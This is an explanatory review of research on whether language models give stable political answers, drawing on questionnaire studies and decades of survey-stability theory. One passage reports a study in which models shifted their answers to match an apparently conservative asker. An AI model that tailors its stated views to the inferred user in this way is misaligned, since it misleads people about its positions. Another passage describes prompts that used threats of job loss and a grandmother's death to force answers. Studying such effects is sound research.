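# Do language models hold stable political opinions, or do they follow the wording of the question?

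## What does it mean to ask a language model for a political opinion?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and since late 2022 researchers have been giving them the opinion questionnaires that pollsters and political websites give to people. Most published scores are left of centre. It is less clear what the scores mean, because the answers can change with details of the question that should not matter.

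For example, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the proposition that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral". GPT-3.5 agreed when the prompt requested its "thoughts" on the proposition and disagreed when the prompt requested its "view". The rest of the prompt was the same, and the researchers had set the randomness of the output to zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A pollster who got both answers from one person would suspect that the person had no real opinion. It is less clear what to suspect of a language model, partly because of how it produces its answers.

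### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a model gives "agree" 60% and "disagree" 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 2 it becomes 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "agree" approaches 100%.

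At temperature zero, a model split 51 to 49 prints the same answer as a model split 99 to 1. If one changed word moves the probability of agreement from 51% to 49%, the printed answer flips. The printed answers therefore do not show whether GPT-3.5 flipped on sex outside marriage because it was almost evenly split or because its probabilities change greatly with the wording.

Researchers can get behind the printed answer by reading the probabilities themselves. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on), ignored every other token and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They called the result the model's opinion distribution, while adding that they did not think the models had opinions of their own. (Whether they could have them depends on one's theory of belief.)

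Repeated sampling can separate the effect of wording from chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) drew 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, wording changed the answers more than chance did, and the content of the statement changed them most. Two draws from the same prompt typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 scale points, two grammatical versions of a statement with the same meaning by 0.63 to 1.23, and two different policy statements by 2.10 to 2.31.

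The elicitation is the full set of choices that go into getting an answer, including the wording, options, sampling and scoring. A stance is the answer's position on a statement (for, against or neither). A model's default stance is the one it gives when the prompt contains no information about the asker and no role for the model to play.

Default stances come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, where people have expressed nearly every political opinion. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a socialist pamphlet as readily as a libertarian blog post. Post-training then gives it a default character and manner of answering. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes how this was done for the first ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample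 answers for the model to imitate and ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer that ranked well.

Training on human feedback can change a model's politics even when nobody sets out to teach it politics. Santurkar and colleagues compared models that had only gone through pretraining with models tuned on human feedback, and the tuned ones matched liberal, educated and wealthy Americans more closely. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates his support among liberals. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), further training on left-coded data deepened a model's left-libertarian placement, while right-coded data erased or reversed it. A default stance can therefore be stable in a finished model and still be easy for a developer to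 change.

### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire of 62 one-sentence statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. Many models will not pick a side unless told to, so most studies add a forced choice, an instruction that requires the model to pick one of the four options.

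The site does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. By their count, 18 statements affect the economic axis and 43 affect the social axis. The remaining statement, about stopping "predator multinationals" from creating monopolies, affects neither. Because there are fewer economic statements, each one counts for more. Changing the answer to an economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social score for a social statement.

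Their reconstruction also shows that a model's score may not reflect its political views. Random answers average out to the centre of the compass, so a model near the centre may be moderate or may be answering without regard to content. Agreeing with every statement also ignores content, but it can push the score towards an edge because the test attaches political meaning to agreement.

Opinion polls avoid the compass altogether. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly surveys a large panel of US adults, and Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of these polls into a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the real answers of 60 demographic groups attached. The score is a similarity between the model's distribution of answers and a group's:

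$$A = \text{average over questions of } \left(1 - \frac{W}{N-1}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of answer options, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If every respondent to a four-option question chose "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0. This measure can show whom a model resembles, but it does not itself place answers on a left-right scale.

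Voting-advice questionnaires compare the respondent with political parties. Before each major German election, the Wahl-O-Mat website publishes 30 to 40 statements on current issues, and the parties answer them. Voters answer the same statements and get a percentage match with each party, as described in *MÖVE* (2026), a test suite for models in the German public sector. The Dutch StemWijzer and the Swiss Smartvote are similar. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) prefer these tools to the PCT because the parties state their own positions, so no questionnaire designer has to decide which answer counts as left. The statements also concern actual policies. However, each questionnaire is specific to one country and one election.

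### The usual result

Language models' left-leaning default is one of the best-replicated findings in this field. Hartmann and colleagues tested ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022. Its answers on the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 German election matched the Greens at 72.4% and the nationalist party at 38.2%, and the PCT placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant. The Greens stayed first or tied for first when the researchers negated the statements, reversed their order or translated them. Newer models lean the same way. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave Smartvote to 66 models from 27 families, and they clustered to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre. The lean also appears outside questionnaires. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places eight models on the libertarian-left side based on the arguments they raise and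 stress in open-ended text.

### Three hypotheses about the answers

Three hypotheses could explain the lean. Under the fixed-stance hypothesis, the model has a side on each statement, and the questionnaire measures it with some noise. Under the question-form hypothesis, the answer depends largely on how the model is asked, and a different but equally reasonable way of asking would have produced a different answer. Under the conditional-disposition hypothesis, the model has a stable rule by which its stance depends on context, such as who seems to be asking, and the default stance is what the rule gives when there is little context.

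These make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one thing and holds the statement constant.

| Hypothesis | New wording, same meaning | New format, such as free text | New apparent asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stance | Same side, apart from noise | Same side | Same side |
| Question form | Side often changes, in no consistent political direction | Side often changes | No more change than any other added sentence would cause |
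| Conditional disposition | Same side, unless the wording carries a political signal | Changes only if the format hints at a different asker or purpose | Side moves in a predictable direction, and does so across many statements |

Repeating a question does very little to distinguish between the three hypotheses. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. When the same prompt was given twice in a day, the two scores had opposite signs in under 1% of pairs for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. This is good evidence that the answers are not random. But the wording, format and asker were the same both times, so all three hypotheses predict this consistency. The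 order of the items did change from day to day, and the scores then differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, which is a real effect of form but a small one on an eleven-point scale.

Changing the wording is more informative, as long as we look at the direction of the change. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differ only in politically contested terms. One version proposes British military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other proposes it to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". These swaps reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The lower rate is much easier to reconcile with the hypothesis that models hold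 fixed stances.

These data also pose a problem for the question-form hypothesis. If the reversals were arbitrary, they should go both ways about equally often. In the free-text answers of all ten models, 7.2% of pairs reversed towards the side that the wording favoured and 0.3% reversed against it, so the reversals seem to follow a rule. But "unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation" do not mean the same thing, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, and a person with firm views on Ukraine might well object to a sentence that mentions the "Kiev regime". Changing "thoughts" to "view" introduces no such political slant, so the GPT-3.5 case seems to be a better example of an answer produced by the form of the question.

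The cleanest way to test whether a model's political answers depend on who is asking is to keep the question the same and change only the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel did this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), and the answers moved sharply to the right when the asker identified as a conservative Republican.

Published estimates disagree about how much of the variation in answers comes from the model and how much comes from the prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) attributes 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis to the context in the prompt, and under 3% on either axis to the choice of model. Barmettler cites a different study from the same year in which the model accounted for over 90% and phrasing for under 2%. These results can both be right, because the contexts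 in the first study were instructions designed to span the whole ideological range, while the second study concerned differences in phrasing. The shares depend on how strongly the prompts push the model toward a position, so they are of little use without knowing what the researcher varied.

The conditional-disposition hypothesis is also the easiest to make trivially true. Any program that turns prompts into answers follows some rule, if the rule can be a complete list of its answers. The hypothesis would then be true of every model and explain nothing, and even the flip from "thoughts" to "view" would count as a disposition. To be worth testing, it has to specify in advance which features of the context matter and in which direction each shifts the answer, and its predictions have to hold for statements that weren't used to find the rule.

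Different hypotheses could be true for different topics. A model could have a fixed stance on abortion, change its answer on gun control depending on who is asking, and answer an obscure question about farm subsidies based only on how it is worded.

### A stance and a worldview

Even a perfectly stable stance on one statement shows little about a model's wider politics. Ceron and colleagues distinguish a political bias, which needs only a preference on a single policy, from a political worldview, which also requires consistency across many policies. They tested for bias first, using 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven countries. They wrote paraphrases, negations and opposites of each statement, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 answers per prompt. They counted a statement as evidence of a model's stances only if the model passed every check on it,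 and then tested for consistency across policies.

On those statements the larger models favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing position. It is debatable how much this mix counts against the models having a worldview, since a voter can consistently want both more wind farms and more police. But it does make "left-wing" a loose description of the models' answers.

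A single score hides differences among a model's answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that xAI's model Grok has a moderate average lean because conservative answers on security offset liberal answers on social justice. A respondent with no strong views could get the same average. A score can also change while the individual answers stay fairly steady. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official and paraphrased versions of the PCT and found that answers to the 62 individual statements remained strongly correlated, yet the placement on the compass shifted with the wording. Any claim about a model's worldview therefore has to rest on the individual answers.

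## How stable are the opinions that people give in surveys?

Many people switch sides when interviewers ask them the same political questions again, and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether those people had opinions in the first place. How unstable human answers are, and why, is relevant to judging whether a language model's answers are too unstable to count as opinions.

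### Converse and the coin-flippers

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used a panel study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. Converse thought the figure for members of Congress would be about 18, but he inferred this from their voting records, not from repeated interviews.

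Two findings count against the obvious explanation, that people changed their minds. First, answers from 1956 predicted the answers from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. Gradual changes of mind would add up over time, so the link should have been weaker over four years than over two. Second, Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, that the overall split of opinion barely moved. Changes in one direction would therefore have had to cancel out nearly all the changes in the other.

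Converse proposed instead that some respondents have a fixed opinion and give it every time, while the rest have no opinion and pick an answer at random because the interviewer seems to expect one. Political scientists call these random answers nonattitudes. Suppose that six of twenty respondents have a fixed opinion and the other fourteen flip a coin each time. On average, seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by luck, which together with the six makes 13 in 20.

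Under this model, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be a coin-flipper, so their second answers should have no correlation with their third. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with real opinions and coin-flippers who happened to give the same answer twice, so their correlation should be well above zero but well below one. Converse tested this on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, which he chose because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change a real opinion about it. The model predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. The model fitted the other policy questions less well, which he attributed to a small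 number of people who really had changed their minds.

Other evidence also suggests that people offer opinions on things they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup poll from the 1970s in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. A third of them either did not know whether the budget was balanced or wrongly thought it was, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a person can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing the figures. Smith also reports experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser which suggest that many people who pick a side when only sides are offered would prefer not to. Explicitly offering "don't know" as an answer typically raised the share of people who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. On a 1978 General Social Survey question about how liberal or conservative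 people were, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%.

### Achen's reply

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same panel and concluded that vague questions and answer categories accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency. On this view, people do have stable opinions, but the vagueness can lead them to give different answers on different days even though their opinion hasn't changed.

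The argument depends on reliability, the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Random error in two measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than the correlation between the things they measure. If we know how reliable each measurement is, we can undo this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. If answers two years apart correlate at 0.40 and each set has a reliability of 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, so the opinions look much more stable than they did before the correction.

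A third interview makes it possible to estimate the reliability without assuming the conclusion. Suppose that the correlation between any two of the three interviews is 0.4. Real changes of opinion accumulate, so they would have made the correlation between the first and third interviews the lowest, whereas random error does not accumulate. Since that correlation is no lower than the others, the whole shortfall from 1 must be error. The reliability is therefore 0.4, and the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.4, or exactly 1. Achen's own model differs in its details, but this simple version shows that the pattern Converse took as a sign of people answering at random would also appear if everyone had a perfectly stable opinion and the questionnaire recorded it badly.

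Converse's test of the switchers does not settle the matter either, at least for an agree-or-disagree question on which opinion is evenly split. Suppose that all twenty people have a fixed opinion, but each gives the opposite answer 23% of the time because the question is vague. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, which is again 13 in 20. The people who switch will again show no correlation at the third interview. Those who gave the same answer twice will show a correlation of about 0.46, the same as a group of six people with fixed opinions and seven who answered at random and happened to repeat themselves. Three yes-or-no answers per person are too few to separate the two theories. Converse's questions had more than two answer categories, so his real test was somewhat more demanding, but it still seems too weak to support the conclusion he drew from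 it.

A better way to tell vague questions from missing opinions is to look at whose answers are unstable. Vague questions should make everyone's answers unstable, whereas missing opinions should be concentrated among people who pay little attention to politics. The early evidence was mixed. Achen found only slight differences between respondents in how well they coped with the questions. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more consistent answers about it. Their answers were nearly as stable as party loyalty, which was far steadier than any policy opinion. If instability mostly goes away when respondents care about the subject, it is difficult to blame the wording.

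Smith criticises both camps for making their distinctions too sharp. If researchers assume that a stable opinion underlies every answer, they will treat any variation as measurement error, and no data could disprove the assumption. But Converse allows only for fixed opinions and pure noise, which leaves out people with weak or confused views, who are presumably common.

### Having reasons on both sides

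In May 1987, a teacher told interviewers that he or she was emphatically in favour of more government services, because the country faced a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use this case to argue that Converse and Achen were both wrong about what an opinion is. The teacher clearly understood the question and had views on it, so the answers were not random. But those views conflicted, and a different one came to mind each time.

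Their theory has three axioms. First, most people hold considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, on both sides of most issues. Second, they answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that are on their mind at that moment. Third, which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, but recently used ones are more likely to. If 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will give a liberal answer 80% of the time, but two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So a person can have a definite and lasting lean and still look nearly as unstable as Converse's respondents.

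Zaller and Feldman tested the theory by asking people what was going through their minds. Interviewers asked 457 people about government job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans in May 1987, and spoke to 360 of them again in June. Half explained their thinking just after they answered each question. Of these, 36% to 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. Before answering, the other half had to say what the main ideas in the question brought to mind, and about 75% of them showed conflict.

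People whose remarks about an issue conflicted also changed their answers more often. Among people who explained themselves after answering, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored one side across both interviews gave the same answer in June as in May, compared with 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced. The balanced groups contained only 7 to 11 people per issue, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and people may list reasons that justify the answer they have just given. The pattern also appeared in the other half of the sample, but it was weaker.

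Zaller and Feldman found that conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether a person would change their answer a month later. The teacher sounded completely sure both times. A coherent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone will give the same opinion next time, which is useful to remember when interpreting a language model's answers.

The theory also predicts that people who can call more considerations to mind will give more stable answers, because an average of many considerations varies less than an average of one or two. Early studies did not find this, but later studies that measured political awareness with knowledge tests did.

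People and models will also look much less stable in a study that counts every changed answer than in one that counts only changes of side. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% of people typically give the same answer after six months, when about 30% would do so by chance. But only 13% of respondents switched sides on a 1980 question about relations with Russia, and only 10% did on a question about government services. Most changes were into or out of the middle category and "unsure". Among people who took a side both times, 76% took the same side on the Russia question and 80% did on the government services question.

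### When the questionnaire supplies the reason

If people answer from whatever is on their mind, an earlier question can change their answers by bringing something else to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Among respondents who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most of them favoured, the figure was 73%.

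People may have had a real opinion on the subject even though the order of two questions changed the result by 36 points. It is quite reasonable to want to admit Russian reporters only if Russia admits American ones. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* calls preferences nonseparable when what a person wants on one issue depends on the outcome of another. It found in two survey experiments that such preferences explained the effects of question order. A respondent with this kind of preference has a stable but conditional opinion, and the first question brings the condition to mind.

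Zaller and Feldman cite work by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, who found that earlier questions had no effect on most people's answers. The people they did affect had mixed feelings about an issue and also considered it very important. In those groups the average effect was 19 points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Sensitivity to context can therefore be a sign that someone cares about an issue but is torn, as well as a sign that they don't care. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that deliberate reframing changed the pattern of support on only two of four issues.

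### Averaging many questions

Random errors partly cancel out when a researcher averages over several questions about the same subject. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, applied this to the old dispute and found that people's positions on broad areas of policy were much more stable than their answers to single questions. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how large the gain can be. For $k$ equally good questions with an average correlation of $r$ between them, the reliability of the average is

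$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If ten questions have an average correlation of 0.4, the reliability of their average is 4/4.6, or about 0.87. Suppose that people's underlying positions correlate at 0.95 from one interview to the next. Answers to a single question with a reliability of 0.4 would then correlate at only 0.38, which Converse might have taken as a sign that people were answering at random. For the same people, the ten-question average would correlate at 0.83.

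More recent work has mostly found the same. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analysed panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a statistical model that separates opinions from the effects of how they were measured. It found surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, even among less politically sophisticated people, which is hard to reconcile with Converse's view of the public.

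But averaging addresses a slightly different question from Converse's. A person may reliably favour more public spending and still have no view on who should run the electricity supply. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible* grants that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs, but doubts that these are complete or coherent enough to amount to preferences. The dispute over single questions remains much as it was in 1975, and *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* still presents it as a choice between absent preferences and flawed survey instruments. Even carefully separating the sources of variation may not settle it. The political scientist Lauderdale splits the variation in people's answers into a part predicted by their other views, a stable part peculiar to the person, and an unstable part, which still contains both measurement error and nonattitudes.

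### Separating error from ambivalence

Unstable answers alone do not show that people lack an opinion. Thirteen matching answers out of twenty could come from a few people with firm opinions and many who answer at random, from people with firm opinions who were asked a vague question, or from people who lean one way but see reasons on both sides. A test of a language model also has to distinguish between these explanations, which is easier in one respect than with people. Someone who is asked the same question thirty times in an afternoon will remember their earlier answers, so researchers studying people had to rely on a few interviews spread over years. With a model that has no memory between conversations, they can repeat the question many times and measure directly whether the answers split 50 to 50 or 77 to 23.

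Repetition does not reduce systematic error, which pushes every answer in the same direction. The standard example is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, which can push a score towards an edge of the Political Compass. If ten statements all lean the same way, acquiescence will inflate the reliability estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula. The remedy is to word some statements so that they lean the other way. Achen could largely dismiss this worry about the American panel because a liberal had to agree with one of the two civil rights questions and disagree with the other.

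Ambivalence is harder to identify, since a respondent who is torn and a respondent with no view will both split their answers 50 to 50. Converse suggested a way to distinguish them. If the proposal becomes a little easier or harder to accept, the torn respondent should favor one side, while the respondent with no view should continue to answer at random. He was confident that the respondents he thought were answering at random would have continued to do so, but he did not run the experiment. It would be easy to run on a language model. If a model is evenly split on a 10% rise in fuel tax, a researcher can ask about rises of 1% and 50% and see whether its answers change.

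## What do models say when they are not forced to pick an answer?

Most of the chatbots available in early 2024 would not complete the Political Compass Test unless the prompt forced them to pick answers. Röttger and colleagues gave its 62 statements to ten models, listing the four answer options without telling the models to choose one. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four OpenAI models never chose an option, and the fourth OpenAI model did so once. The highest rate was 75.8% of the statements, from a version of Mistral 7B. All ten models are now obsolete, but the study shaped the debate because earlier work had mostly hidden this behaviour. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that gave the test to a language model had used prompts designed to make it pick an option.

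The researchers then read 100 of the answers that didn't count as a choice. In 95 of them, the model said it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and it refused to answer in only 6. Some answers fell into more than one of these groups, so in at least 17 the model said it could not express an opinion and also argued for one side.

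Forcing models to pick an answer worked on some and not on others. The mildest instruction was to answer only with the label of an option, and the harshest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied at least 80.6% of the time, and one version of Mistral always did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when threats were added. GPT-4 gave almost no usable answers, whatever the threat. A forced-choice study therefore measures only the models that comply, which may not be the ones people use most.

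Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure is a poor basis for conclusions about it. This seems right as a warning, but a forced answer may still reflect a real leaning. Pollsters face a milder version of this problem, since some people pick a side only because nobody offered them "don't know", and some of them presumably do lean one way. A more useful test is whether the model's answer stays the same when the researcher asks in a slightly different way.

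### Ten ways of asking for an opinion

For this test the researchers used the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They worded the opening question ten ways without changing its meaning, and kept the statements and options fixed. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to state its opinion. Mistral's scores moved from −3.6 and −5.2 to −6.0 and −3.5 when "perceives" replaced "perspective" in the prompt.

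Each of these shifts covers about three points on a 20-point axis. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass site's 2020 chart, although the site places the two quite close together. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten versions, but a researcher ranking them against other models could have got almost any result, depending on the version used.

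The individual answers were less stable than the quadrant. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements in some versions and disagreed with them in others, and Mistral did so with 14. The researchers concluded that the models had something like a settled position on some statements and drew from a wider range of opinions on others. They advised limiting claims to the setting a study has tested.

Newer models seem less affected by this kind of rewording, at least in their overall scores. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, with ten opening questions based on the same paraphrases. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the choice of model accounted for 96.9% of the variation in scores and the opening question for 0.5%. Wording would account for a small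 share in any group of models whose scores differ widely, and a total score can stay the same while individual answers flip in opposite directions. But the result makes it hard to treat GPT-3.5's swings as typical of language models.

### A one-way change in free text

The last experiment in the 2024 study removed the answer options. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to discuss each statement in a blog post, in an opinion piece or on a podcast, and used GPT-4 to classify the resulting texts. They also told the models to take a clear stance, so the models still had to pick a side even though they answered in free text.

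GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with the same 19 in free text. Mistral did this for 23 statements. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

If changes were equally likely to go either way, all 19 would go from agreement to disagreement about once in 500,000 tries. Related statements probably change together, so the true odds are less extreme, but random answering that favors neither direction is not a serious explanation. A model that ignored the statements and simply agreed less often when writing prose would also produce changes in one direction, so that possibility needs a separate check.

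In a sample of 200 free-text answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the models agreed 16% of the time and disagreed 79% of the time. A model that agreed at random 16% of the time would agree at least once across the ten free-text prompts for about 82% of statements ($1-0.84^{10}$), and so would give mixed answers on about 51 of the 62. GPT-3.5 gave mixed answers on only 13 and Mistral on 10. The content of the statement therefore clearly mattered, and the change of format also pushed the answers in one direction.

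A tendency to disagree in free text would explain the difference between the formats at least as well as acquiescence, which would probably produce more agreement in a questionnaire than in an essay. If the models agreed with 16% of all the statements in free text, that is about 10 statements. Neither model changed from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text, so both must have agreed with those 10 in multiple choice as well, along with the 19 or 23 that changed. That makes roughly 29 statements for GPT-3.5 and 33 for Mistral, or about half of the test. Agreeing with half is unremarkable when the statements point in different political directions, and agreeing with only one in six is odder.

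So the bias may lie in the free text, where Röttger and colleagues mention a general tendency to disagree. Perhaps this is because the statements are blunt. Someone might tick "agree" next to "the freer the market, the freer the people" but, when writing a whole blog post about it, think of enough exceptions to end up against it. Comparing the formats shows only that one produces more agreement than the other, not which one is biased. To find that out, researchers have to give the model both a statement and its opposite.

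Among the answers that changed on economic statements, 66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral moved to the right. Among those that changed on social statements, 84.6% and 69.2% became more libertarian. These figures don't establish that the models are more right-wing in prose than in questionnaires, because nearly all the changes run from agreement to disagreement, and such a change moves an answer to the right whenever the statement has a left-wing wording. The shifts may reflect the wording of the test more than the models' politics.

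### Do questionnaire answers predict what models write?

By the rough count above, these two models agreed again in free text with only about a third of the statements they had agreed with in multiple choice. They usually repeated their disagreements, but this is weak evidence of consistency because they disagreed with nearly everything in free text.

People rarely ask a chatbot to defend a Political Compass statement, so later studies started from what users actually request. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 1.77 million prompts from chat logs and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. They combined each template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad") to make 2.49 million prompts. They then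 ran a subset with 1,000 templates on eight models from late 2024, generating five texts per prompt. A model then classified each text into one of six categories: only for, mostly for, balanced, mostly against, only against, or refusal.

With the neutral version, at least half of each model's texts fell into a single category on more than 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened on 180 of the 212 issues. The dominant category was balanced text on 69 of them, and the model took a side on the other 111. Consistency across a thousand different writing tasks is much harder to attribute to chance wording than consistency across ten repetitions of a questionnaire.

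The default stances also persisted to some extent when the prompt asked for a different one. When told to, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 issues and mostly critical ones on 197. But the more one-sidedly favourable its default texts on an issue were, the fewer purely critical texts it produced on request (a correlation of −0.65). This could mean that the model had a stance that the instruction only partly overrode, or that some issues are hard to argue against, such as "helping the homeless", which was among those GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably.

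Models lean in the same political direction in the writing tasks as in the questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues compared the models' positions on 20 issues with those of American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models differed from Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average and from Republican voters by about 0.8. The models clearly opposed the death penalty, while Democratic voters were evenly divided. The researchers acknowledge that these 20 issues, which happened to appear in both datasets, are limited evidence for placing a model in American politics. They also point out that a model could support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, without intending to favor a party.

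### How neutral is a neutral request?

All of this depends on the neutral prompts being neutral. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested this by comparing two kinds of prompt. The templated prompts inserted an issue into a template, as IssueBench does. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the fully synthetic prompts from scratch, modelling them on real ones. People who ranked the prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them placed the fully synthetic ones almost level with real prompts and the templated ones well below. Chalkidis then gave GPT 5.4 mini 2,700 prompts of each kind, covering six topics and three tasks: writing, looking for information and asking for the model's opinion.

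The neutral templated prompts produced answers that were 0.48 points from the midpoint on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. For the fully written prompts the figure was 0.07. Most of the difference came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. The averages for neutral requests for the model's opinion show the pattern:

| Topic | Templated prompts | Fully written prompts | Side that the larger figure favours |
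|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.03 | 0.30 | Urgent action |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1.16 | 0.26 | Ukraine |
| Immigration | 0.09 | 0.02 | More open policy |
| AI adoption | 0.03 | 0.00 | Faster adoption |
| Israel and Palestine | 0.00 | 0.02 | Palestinians |
| US, Israel and Iran | 0.06 | 0.00 | US and Israel |

Chalkidis blames the phrases he had to fit into the templates. The phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" already suggests who is at fault, and the model answers accordingly. A study that used such prompts would attribute to the model a stance the researcher put into the question.

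This is a serious problem for templated studies, although it doesn't apply directly to the IssueBench results, because Chalkidis wrote his own phrases and many of the IssueBench ones are bare names such as "capitalism". But others, such as "the reduction of carbon emissions", name a goal, and it is hard to write about a goal without seeming to favour it.

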